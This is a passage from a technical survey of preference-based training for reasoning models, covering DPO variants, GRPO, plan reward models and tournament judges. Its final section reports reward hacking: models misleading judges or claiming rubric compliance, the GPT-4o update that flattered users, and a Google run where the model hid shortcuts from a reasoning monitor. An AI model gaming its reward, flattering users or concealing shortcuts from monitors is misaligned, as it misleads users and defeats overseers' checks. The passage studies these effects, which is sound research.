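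The extra term in the table is the simplest remedy, and Chia and colleagues use a version of it that rewards the model for writing the whole correct solution. DPOP adds a penalty whenever a preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy, though *Rethinking DPO* argues that it has the same underlying problem as DPO. Pipano and colleagues divide β by p/p_ref for each episode. If the preferred episode has become half as likely, its β doubles, which counteracts the fall. On summaries of Reddit posts, this reduced the problem and performed about as well as DPO, but summaries are a much easier case than long reasoning.

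Whatever the remedy, it helps to track the probabilities of the preferred and rejected episodes separately during training. A drop in the probability of the preferred episodes may be a sign of trouble, but it doesn't prove that training has failed, because the model may be writing different programs rather than fewer. Counting how often the model uses each strategy on new problems shows whether it is writing fewer.

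### Eight strategies, trained in two stages

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* tests DPO on the choice of strategy. The method, CU-DPO, uses eight prompts: calculate directly, go step by step, work backwards, find an alternative method, verify as you go, use algebra, use concrete numbers, or start from the concepts. The model attempted each of 450 problems from three collections of advanced mathematics once with each prompt. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then scored each attempt from 0 to 1 based on correctness, efficiency and coherence.

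The first stage trains the choice of strategy. It pairs the highest-scoring attempt at each problem with each of the other seven. Using every possible pair would add 21 pairs per problem that only rank the weaker strategies against one another.

The second stage is meant to improve execution. Over up to five rounds, the model rewrote attempts that had scored below 0.4, keeping the same strategy. Of these 1,247 attempts, 1,095 reached at least 0.6. The plan was then to pair better and worse attempts that used the same strategy.

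After the first stage, seven models chose the judge's highest-scored strategy 68–78% of the time, up from 35–46%. Choosing at random would give 12.5%. The table shows the number of problems solved by one of these models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Training used only problems from the first three collections.

| Test | Before training | After choice stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
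| DeepMath | 64.2% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| HARDMath2 | 42.1% | 43.7% | 48.7% |
| ProofNet | 38.5% | 37.8% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K | 69.8% | 71.2% | 72.3% |
| MATH-500 | 59.5% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| U-MATH | 6.9% | 6.7% | 8.2% |

The full method raised each of the seven models' scores by about six percentage points, averaged over the three training collections. Ordinary DPO, which used only right-or-wrong labels, raised scores there by about one point. On the other three tests, the full method's average gains were between 0.2 and 3.0 points. On DeepMath, the trained DeepSeek model scored slightly higher than the 68.9% that the untrained model reached by majority vote over eight attempts, which used eight times as much compute. With other sets of strategies, the method raised the same model's scores by about five points on both a programming test and a causal reasoning test.

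### What "choosing the right strategy" measured

The large rise in selection accuracy had little effect on the number of problems solved. The choice stage alone raised the models' average results on the training collections by only 0.2 to 0.9 points, and six of the 21 individual results got worse.

One reason may be that the "best" strategy was partly luck. Each strategy was run only once, so an arithmetic slip could decide the winner. The judge's scores were also noisy, varying with a standard deviation of 0.087 when it scored the same attempts again. If all eight attempts at a problem were equally good, normally distributed noise of that size would still put the top attempt about 0.14 ahead of the others on average. The actual average lead was 0.32 on HARDMath2 and 0.20 on DeepMath, but only 0.12 on ProofNet, so the ProofNet labels could be mostly noise.

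The trained models must have learned something systematic, because noise can't be predicted on new problems. But what they learned may be the judge's taste. The judge gave credit for efficiency and coherence as well as correctness, so it could prefer a strategy because it looked tidy.

The team defends the labels mainly by pointing out that the top-scoring attempts on DeepMath were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the rest. This shows that the judge could often recognise a correct solution once it was finished, but not that the same strategy would win again on a second run.

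The second stage's data also separated strategy from execution less cleanly than planned. Of its 2,680 pairs, 1,989 compared two original attempts. Each strategy had only one original attempt per problem, so these pairs must have compared different strategies. Most of the gain in solved problems came after this stage, but the experiment can't show how much came from strategy and how much from execution.

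CU-DPO's advantage also depends on having enough data. With a quarter of the second-stage pairs, ordinary DPO predicted unseen comparisons slightly better on all three models tested, for example 46.8% against 45.6% on the DeepSeek model. With all the pairs, CU-DPO did better, at 58.9% against 56.4%. A project with only a few hundred comparisons has little reason to choose the more complicated method.

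Some of the published statistics are wrong. The paper gives p-values below 0.0001 for the advantage over ordinary DPO, based on three training runs per method. With so few runs, its test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.003 to 0.005, which is still reasonable evidence that the difference didn't come from the random seed. The score of 64.2% before training supposedly comes from one pass over 150 problems, but no whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives that percentage.

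A stronger test would run every strategy many times on new problems and define the best one by its success rate. It would also compare the trained model with one that always works step by step, because that strategy had the highest accuracy of the eight, at 64.8% on the two collections with checkable answers.

### Judging the answer but training the reasoning

The judge reads the reasoning in CU-DPO, but an earlier method, Thought Preference Optimization, trains the reasoning without showing it to the judge. Researchers at Meta and two American universities introduced this method in *Thinking LLMs* (2024). They prompted a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write private thoughts before its answer and sampled several attempts at each instruction. A judge model compared only the answers. The researchers then used the best and worst attempts, including the thoughts, as a DPO pair and repeated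 the process with the updated model.

At first, thinking made the model's answers worse. After several rounds of training, the model won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 37.3% on Arena-Hard, where an automated judge compares its answers with a reference model's. A model trained the same way but without thoughts scored about four points lower on each test.

The same design could train the model to choose between A and C without anyone reading the programs or the prose. Because the judge never sees the reasoning, the model isn't rewarded for making it look impressive. But a good answer leads to a reward for everything that came before it, including a poor plan that happened to work.

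### Preferring shorter or longer reasoning

Models trained on verifiable rewards often keep reasoning after they have solved a problem, or pursue approaches that don't help solve it. If the final answer is correct, training rewards these unnecessary steps too. *ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences to remove them while keeping long reasoning where a problem needs it.

The method starts with a correct trajectory and cuts steps off the end, making the model answer immediately from what remains. A binary search finds the shortest opening that still leads to the right answer. The method then removes steps from the middle, starting with those the model attended to least when writing its answer. The shorter version is preferred if it still leads to the right answer, and the longer one is preferred otherwise, so the preferred length depends on the problem.

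Most steps appear in both versions, so ordinary DPO would try to make the same text both more and less likely. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the loss only to selected parts. After a successful cut, training discourages the removed steps and encourages the step that now follows the gap. After a failed cut, it discourages the jump across the gap and the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues combine this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers relative to other attempts at the same problem.

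On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, average length fell from 10,234 tokens to 4,496 (56%), and average accuracy on five tests rose from 64.6% to 67.4%. A simple length penalty shortened responses by a similar amount but left accuracy slightly below the original model's. The reduction was 54% on GSM8K and 40% on the harder 2025 AIME, so the model kept a larger share of its reasoning on difficult problems. Three other models used 39–43% fewer tokens and became one to two points more accurate.

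On Qwen3-8B, accuracy depended on where the loss applied. The full method reached 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO alone. Applying the preferences to whole trajectories reduced accuracy to 75.8%, below GRPO alone. Using the selective preferences without GRPO gave 73.6%.

This kind of training could also change which strategy a model tries first. If a model starts the savings account problem in prose, gives up and then solves it with a program, the method may cut the prose and teach the model to start with the program. But the test for a cut is easy to pass, because the remaining steps already contain most of the work. They may lead to the right answer even if the model would never have thought of the program without first getting stuck. Running each strategy from the beginning, as *HRBench* does with its thinking modes, avoids this problem but requires a full episode for each strategy.

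## Reinforcement learning with scores or rankings from comparisons

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of episodes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new episodes throughout training, so a checker, a reward model or a judge has to score or rank them. The most common algorithm for this kind of training is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

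### How GRPO works

For each problem, the model samples a group of episodes, and each episode gets a reward. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each one did than the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes every token in an episode slightly more likely if the episode's advantage is positive, and slightly less likely if it is negative. A limit on how far each token's probability can move in one round keeps the steps small, and the usual KL penalty also applies. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

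Suppose the model attempts the savings account problem eight times, six with strategy A (prose) and twice with strategy C (a program). Three of the A episodes and both C episodes reach the right answer. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The advantages of the C episodes add up to 1.55, and those of the A episodes to −1.55. Training therefore makes C more likely, although nobody compared the two strategies directly.

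Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary zero point that Bradley–Terry scores have on each problem.

Like other methods, GRPO mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. After training, the *DeepSeekMath* model's majority vote over several attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not rise. This fits the results of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose models learned to choose between known strategies but never invented a new one.

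### Fresh episodes or stored pairs

GRPO uses a different loss from ordinary DPO, and it learns from the current model's episodes instead of stored pairs. Stored pairs contain an earlier model's mistakes, which may have become rare by the middle of training.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two differences by also running DPO on fresh pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with an answer checker and, separately, on ordinary chat requests with a reward model.

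| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The choice of loss made little difference when the episodes were fresh. They did not have to be completely fresh, since DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 even when the team updated the model that generated them only once every 100 training steps.

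This makes some other comparisons hard to interpret. In *ARPO* (2025), agents that operate a computer succeeded on 26.0% of tasks after GRPO and 22.4% after DPO on stored trajectories. The gap could come from the age of the trajectories rather than from using rewards instead of pairs.

Stored pairs still make sense when new episodes take a lot of work to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents that research questions on the web, where every new episode needs many searches. It samples several trajectories per task in advance and pairs the two best with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Stored pairs also make sense when people do the judging, because they could not keep up with a model that produces tens of thousands of episodes during training.

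GRPO has another weakness that matters for choosing strategies. If the episodes in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Lanchantin and colleagues had the same difficulty in their DPO runs and had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch.

Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, get around this with fixed rules that sort fresh episodes into four levels, from badly formatted to fully correct. The method pairs episodes from different levels. If all the episodes are at the top level, it makes them all more likely, and if they share a lower level, it makes them all less likely. Another option is to compare the episodes in the group on something the checker misses, such as the quality of their plans.

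### A reward for the plan

*From Outcomes to Strategies* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method called SURE. It first teaches a model to write a plan before answering, then rewards the model for good plans as well as correct answers.

To build the preference data, the team had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters write eight plans for each of 32,000 problems and carry out each plan 24 times, for a total of about 6.1 million attempts. The eight plans for each problem form 28 pairs, giving 896,000 possible comparisons. The confidence filter described earlier kept 53,464 of them, or 6%, because 24 runs of each plan were not enough to show which was better for most pairs.

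A much larger Qwen model then read each remaining pair, with the supposed winner marked but without seeing how often the plans had succeeded, and rejected 5,051 labels as unreasonable. This check can remove lucky results, but it can also remove plans that work better than they look. The large model also wrote 17,197 extra pairs, each containing a sound plan and a plausible one with a deliberate flaw, such as an unsuitable theorem. Together, the two sources gave 65,610 pairs.

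A reward model, which reads only the problem and the plan, learns from these pairs with a modified Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse − 0.5) + 0.02 × (r_better² + r_worse²).

The 0.5 pushes the model to leave a clear gap between the two scores. The last term keeps scores close to zero, which sets a zero point that comparisons alone don't determine.

During reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at each of 7,200 problems and goes through the problems three times, for a total of 172,800 episodes. The plan scores in each group are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward for an episode is

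reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × correct × plan score,

where "correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0. A correct, properly formatted answer gets 1.0 if its plan score is 1 and 0.6 if its plan score is −1. A wrong answer gets at most 0.1, however good its plan looked. In a group of eight, a rescaled score can't fall below −2.65, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

When all the answers in a group are right, only the plan scores separate them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up those differences, so the small weight of 0.2 no longer limits their effect. When all the answers are wrong, the plan scores have no effect. SURE therefore can't steer the model towards a better plan on a problem it never solves, which is where a change of strategy might help most.

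### What the plan scores added

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests. Both versions of GRPO started from the model that had learned to write plans.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.61% | 46.99% | 16.39% |
| After supervised training on plans | 58.37% | 59.36% | 17.24% |
| GRPO without plan scores | 58.37% | 57.92% | 19.15% |
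| GRPO with plan scores (SURE) | 60.24% | 60.56% | 22.08% |

On Qwen3-4B, 11.76 of the 13.63 points gained came from supervised training, before the preferences had any effect. Writing a plan first seems to have helped in itself, because supervised training on solutions without separate plans reached only 53.85%, even with the same teacher model and a similar output length.

SURE improved Qwen3-8B by 1.20 points compared with the model before reinforcement learning. Its lead over plain GRPO was larger, at 2.64 points, because plain GRPO had made the model worse. The Llama model benefited most, and the plan scores accounted for about half of its total improvement.

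The smaller gains are uncertain. The average gives each test equal weight, but three of the four have only 30 or 40 problems. Half of SURE's gain over plain GRPO on Qwen3-4B came from the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a school competition. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten attempts per problem but did not report repeated training runs, so their results don't show how much accuracy varies between runs.

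To test whether the plan scores predict success, they also had the trained Qwen3-4B model write 20 plans for each of 600 problems and carry out each plan once. The highest-scored fifth of plans for each problem led to correct answers 80.88% of the time, compared with 77.14% for the lowest fifth, a difference of 3.74 points. More than half of that difference lay between the top fifth and the next, and the lower four fifths were within 1.62 points of one another. The reward model may therefore be better at spotting an unusually good plan than at ranking ordinary ones. Most of the problems were also fairly easy for this model, which left little room for a plan to make a difference.

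A second test used plans written before reinforcement learning and ran each one eight times. The reward model ranked pairs of plans correctly 68.1% of the time when Qwen3-4B carried them out, 64.8% for Qwen3-8B and 64.6% for the Llama model. Its rankings therefore carry over well enough for one reward model to serve several models.

Removing parts of the method had modest effects. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 59.69% without the pairs based on repeated runs and 59.90% without the pairs written by the large model. When the plan score also counted for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 59.25%. That version's accuracy peaked after the second pass through the problems and then declined, possibly because the model had begun to write plans that scored well but didn't work.

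Adding a reward model that scores individual steps raised accuracy to 61.93%, compared with 60.42% for step scores alone. This fits the idea that choosing a plan and carrying it out are partly separate skills. But none of these results show which methods the trained models chose, so they may only have written clearer plans for the same methods.

The reported compute is also incomplete. Reinforcement learning took 174 GPU-hours with plan scores and 168 without. PTA-GRPO, a rival method that tests plans by running them during training, took 235. But SURE's figure leaves out 376 GPU-hours for building the pairs (47 hours on eight GPUs) and another 18 or so for training the reward model. The pairs were built on cheaper chips, so the hours aren't directly comparable. If they were, SURE would use fewer total GPU-hours than PTA-GRPO only from the seventh training run. Building the pairs in 47 hours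 would also require each GPU to finish about 4.5 attempts per second, so either the attempts were short or the figure is too low.

### Ranking whole trajectories

SURE needs an answer checker, and none exists for a holiday itinerary. *ArenaRL* (Zhang et al., January 2026) instead uses an automated judge to rank the episodes within each group.

They do this because, as explained earlier, scores given separately bunch together as an agent improves. Suppose four itineraries deserve scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as it would give scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This is harmless if the order is right, but if each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the judge will put two neighbouring itineraries in the wrong order 24% of the time, and the model will learn from the wrong order as strongly as it would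 from the right one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in training a language model. When responses were scored separately, the scores in each group fell within about a quarter of the available range. Rewards based on pairwise verdicts worked better. Each new response was compared with a fixed response, in the same order for the whole group, so any advantage from coming first applied equally to every new response and cancelled out.

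The judge in *ArenaRL* reads the request and each attempt's written reasoning, tool calls and final answer. It scores the two attempts side by side, then again with their order reversed, and the attempt with the higher total wins. As described in the paper, the judge doesn't see what the tools returned, so it can't fully check an answer against the search results behind it.

Comparing every pair of attempts takes N(N − 1)/2 match-ups for a group of N. To save time, the team uses a knockout tournament with seeding:

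1. The model writes one attempt by always choosing the most likely next token, and the others by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the other attempts with the first one, which gives a rough order.
3. The best attempt in that order meets the worst, the second-best meets the second-worst, and so on. Winners go through to the next round.
4. An attempt's final rank depends on how far it got. Average scores from earlier match-ups separate attempts that went out in the same round.

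The seeding stops two of the best attempts from meeting in the first round, where one would be eliminated. The two stages take N − 1 match-ups each, so eight attempts need 14 match-ups instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and 16 attempts need 30 instead of 120. With four attempts, both methods need six.

The team trained a travel-planning agent with five tournament formats, using groups of eight. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's win rate against reference itineraries from strong commercial models was 16.4%, excluding ties.

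| Format | Match-ups for eight attempts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone against one fixed attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with similar records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Knockout after two defeats, no seeding | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Everyone against everyone | 28 | 32.9% |

All five formats clearly helped. But with only 250 test requests, differences of a few points between them could be due to chance, so the case for the seeded knockout rests partly on how few comparisons it needs.

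### From ranks to advantages

The tournament produces an order, which the method turns into rewards that GRPO can use. If the best attempt has rank 0 and the worst has rank N − 1,

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1).

For four attempts, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.373, so the advantages are:

| Place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.34 |
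| Second | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1.34 |

Four excellent itineraries get the same values as four useless ones, so training makes two of the excellent ones less likely and two of the useless ones more likely. With a checker, all four attempts in either group would have an advantage of zero.

Always having a signal is useful when the differences are real, but it can exaggerate a judge's small preferences between strategies. Suppose a group has two A episodes and two C episodes, all correct, and the judge slightly prefers C. The C episodes rank first and second, and their advantages add up to 1.79. That pushes the model towards C almost as hard as an answer checker would if both A episodes had been wrong, when the C advantages would add up to 2.00.

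*Reasoning Arena* (2026) limits this risk by using tournaments only for groups whose trajectories a checker can't separate. As each new trajectory finishes, the judge compares it with the best, worst and median of the earlier ones. A group of 16 needs fewer than 48 comparisons, and the judge can compare the fast trajectories before the slow ones finish. Small preferences are still a problem in groups where every answer is right, so a developer who uses tournaments should allow ties or give these groups less weight.

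### How much of the gain came from ranking?

With groups of 16, the *ArenaRL* agent won 41.8% of its travel-planning comparisons, while an agent trained by GRPO on separate scores won 16.4%, no more than before training. On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% and 25.2%, counting only attempts that produced a valid report. The *ArenaRL* agent produced one in 99% of attempts and the GRPO agent in 17%, so much of the benefit on research tasks may have come from learning to finish before running out of space.

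The comparison changed both the form of the reward and what the judge read. The judge for the GRPO agents read only the final answers, while the tournament judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. The judges in the final test looked at the reasoning too, so they tested the GRPO agents partly on something they had not been trained on. Training GRPO with a separate score for each whole trajectory would show how much ranking contributes, but Zhang and colleagues did not report that experiment. *Prioritizing the Best* did include such a step, and most of its improvement came from scoring the reasoning at all.

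Some of the gain may also come from the judges' shared preferences, because Qwen3-Max was both the judge during training and one of the two judges in the test. But those preferences are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since automated verdicts matched human ones 73.9% of the time.

Some of the other results depend less on these judges. The team also used the method on data from Amap, a Chinese map service. On place searches with explicit criteria, accuracy apparently rose from 75% to 83%, and on open-ended travel requests the company's main quality measure rose from 69% to 80%. But the team gives few details of either test.

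Larger groups also raised the win rate on travel planning, from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. A larger group is more likely to include an unusually good attempt, and perhaps a rarely used strategy, for the model to learn from.

### Comparing an episode with its own beginning

Comparisons can also indicate when a model should stop reasoning. *WS-GRPO* (Mundada, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a preference model on correct and incorrect episodes. During GRPO, this model compares each partial solution with the same solution one step earlier. The results go into the reward to encourage steps that make progress and discourage those that add nothing.

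The team compared the method with two versions of GRPO on four tests, using two Qwen models. In six of the eight cases, its answers were 18–93% shorter than those of the briefer baseline. But its accuracy was 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points below the better baseline in all eight. The trained models averaged about two steps in every case, from school word problems to advanced mathematics, so they seem to have learned to answer briefly in general rather than to judge when to stop.

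The preference model may not be the main cause. The reward also separately penalises solutions with fewer than three or more than six steps, and the published formula gives a higher reward when the preference model favours the earlier, shorter version, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Using the method to choose strategies risks favouring a strategy that reaches an answer quickly over one that needs a long set-up before it makes visible progress.

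### Choosing between a reward model and a tournament

Plan scores and tournaments suit different tasks.

| | Reward model for plans (SURE) | Tournament (*ArenaRL*) |
|---|---|---|
| Work before training | Millions of attempts to build the pairs | None beyond choosing a judge and writing a rubric |
| Work for a group of eight | Eight short scoring calls | 28 long judge calls, counting both orders |
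| Checkable answers | Needed for the pairs and the reward | Not needed |
| What the judgement covers | The plan alone | Plan, execution, tool use and presentation together |

Running tournaments takes much more compute than scoring plans with a reward model. For SURE's 21,600 groups, tournaments would have required about 605,000 judge calls, each comparing two whole episodes, whereas scoring the plans added only about six GPU-hours. Tournaments are therefore more attractive for short training runs or tasks that change often, while a reward model is worth training when developers can reuse it.

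*Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives another argument for separate scores. When each attempt is compared with only a few others, its reward depends partly on which ones. The method therefore uses pairs to train a reward model and separate scores to train the image generator, much as SURE does for plans. Scores can still bunch together. A fixed reward model gives the same plan the same score every time, so repeated scoring adds no noise, but it also repeats any mistake.

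A fixed reward model can also become outdated, because the trained model may come to write plans unlike those in the original pairs. In SURE, the gap between the highest and lowest fifths did not shrink over the three passes, but it might with longer training. A tournament always compares current episodes, though its judge may struggle with long ones, as the tests on Plan-RewardBench showed.

SURE has the clearer signal for teaching strategy, because a persuasive explanation or a lucky calculation can't improve a plan's score, and its pairs are based mostly on how often plans worked. The training step is less precise, since GRPO, like ordinary DPO, applies the same training signal to every token in the episode. *ArenaRL* mixes strategy and execution from the start, because its judge gives one verdict on the whole trajectory. *ArenaFlow* tries to improve on this by distributing the tournament's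 result across parts of the trajectory, but that result still comes from judging the trajectory as a whole.

When answers can be checked, it makes sense to teach the model to write a plan first, then train it with the checker alone, and add plan scores only if they improve accuracy on new problems. For open-ended tasks, a tournament is more practical, with people checking a sample of its verdicts. A model that has to do both kinds of work should be trained on both. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on chat requests with a reward model, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they mixed in math problems with a checker, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the model's chat responses did slightly better than with chat training alone.

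## How systems learn to exploit the judge, and what that does to written reasoning

Training on scores works only as long as high scores go to good episodes. Every reward model and automated judge makes mistakes, and training reinforces behaviour that they score too highly. At first, the score and true quality rise together. With more training, the score usually keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimization*, and the behaviour that earns undeserved scores *reward hacking*.

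### The shape of the curve

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. The team then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to check the true quality of the language model's answers.

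Let d be the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gain in true quality = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 1/3.

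| d | KL distance | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.15 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 2.46 (the peak) |
| 12 | 144 | 2.06 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training a larger language model on the same reward model did not make over-optimization worse.

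DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Among episodes that score 2 points above the mean, true quality then averages 1 point above the mean. Average quality keeps rising with the score, at half the rate.

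A fall happens only if the reward model is wrong about new kinds of episodes. In the original comparisons, solutions that checked their answer may usually have been better, so the reward model learned that checking is good. Training could then produce a solution to the savings account problem that checks its answer nine times, something no judge had seen. Gao and colleagues give a similar example with long answers, and they expect this kind of error to explain most of the fall in their experiments.

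*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model judges. It treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The bias can favour answers that are long, agree with the user or assert their own quality. Noise averages out over many episodes, but a bias, such as some judges' preference for needless tool calls, shifts the score in the same direction every time.

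But quality doesn't have to follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. It also cites an analysis in which quality could improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the judge's errors favour features that training can easily increase.

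### Exploiting current judges

In many recent experiments, a language-model judge awards points for each criterion in a rubric that an answer meets. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), this kind of training raised a model's coverage of the criteria for medical consultations by five points. But the appropriateness of its answers, which the reward did not include, fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two judges from different model families then compared medical answers without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all. Both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, however, so whether this kind of reward helps or harms can depend on the task.

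In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to claim that their answers were correct or met the rubric, and the judge could give high scores for this. The scores fell when a judge regraded the suspicious answers and had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Late in one run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of the prompts, so GRPO could no longer use the rubric scores to rank the answers to those prompts.

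Legal reasoning is one example where answers can be checked. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model through the early part of a 476-step GRPO run. The last column of the table measures how much the answers sounded like a lawyer's.

| Training step | Reward | Right answers out of 84 | Lawyerly style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 | 0.937 |

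The exact size of this fall is uncertain because the test had only 84 questions. The result after full training is much clearer, because on 320 other questions, 141 of the model's answers went from right to wrong and only four went from wrong to right. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

A stronger judge may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored much higher with a separate gold-standard judge. But they did so by learning to write answers that misled judges, and these answers also scored well with Arena-Hard's automated judge. A good result on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned to exploit its judge.

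### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

People can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

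The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. Users rate one response at a time with these buttons instead of comparing two, but the reward still favors responses they approve of, as pairwise preferences do. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including one to the model's memory of past chats, had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

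For example, suppose a user is sure that the savings account takes ten years to pass $1,000. A response that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, while one that agrees scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 10% of the weight, the correction wins by 0.77 to 0.63. At 50%, agreement wins by 0.75 to 0.65. Agreement starts to win once approval's weight exceeds a third, even though the individual scores stay the same.

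OpenAI's standard test results mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial also measured approval, so it was likely to miss the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

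OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial in which users could give feedback. It did not publish an experiment that removed each of the update's changes in turn, so how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

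### When a penalty reached the reasoning

All these examples concern answers, which users can see and sometimes check. Written reasoning is harder to judge because the text may not match how the model reached its answer. If a judge rewards reasoning that sounds careful, the model can learn to raise its score either by reasoning more carefully or by making the text sound careful without changing how it works.

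*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes evidence Google found of a related problem in one of its training runs. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

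Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), explains that the 61% refers to words associated with shortcuts, not to the shortcuts themselves. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions actually became 26% more common.

By these figures, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start were silent and 89 were mentioned. If the total grew by 26%, there were 126 by the end, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

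In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the penalty caused the change in wording. But the affected run was small and not part of any released model, and Google estimated the number of shortcuts from features of the solutions. The result shows that the effect can happen, though its size could differ in a large model.

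### Should anyone judge the reasoning?

One reason to judge reasoning is that a final answer can hide wrong steps. For example, a calculation can leave out a year of interest and still give the same answer, nine. A judge that reads each step can catch such errors early. It can also improve *credit assignment*, which means working out which parts of an episode deserve reward, by penalising only the step that failed.

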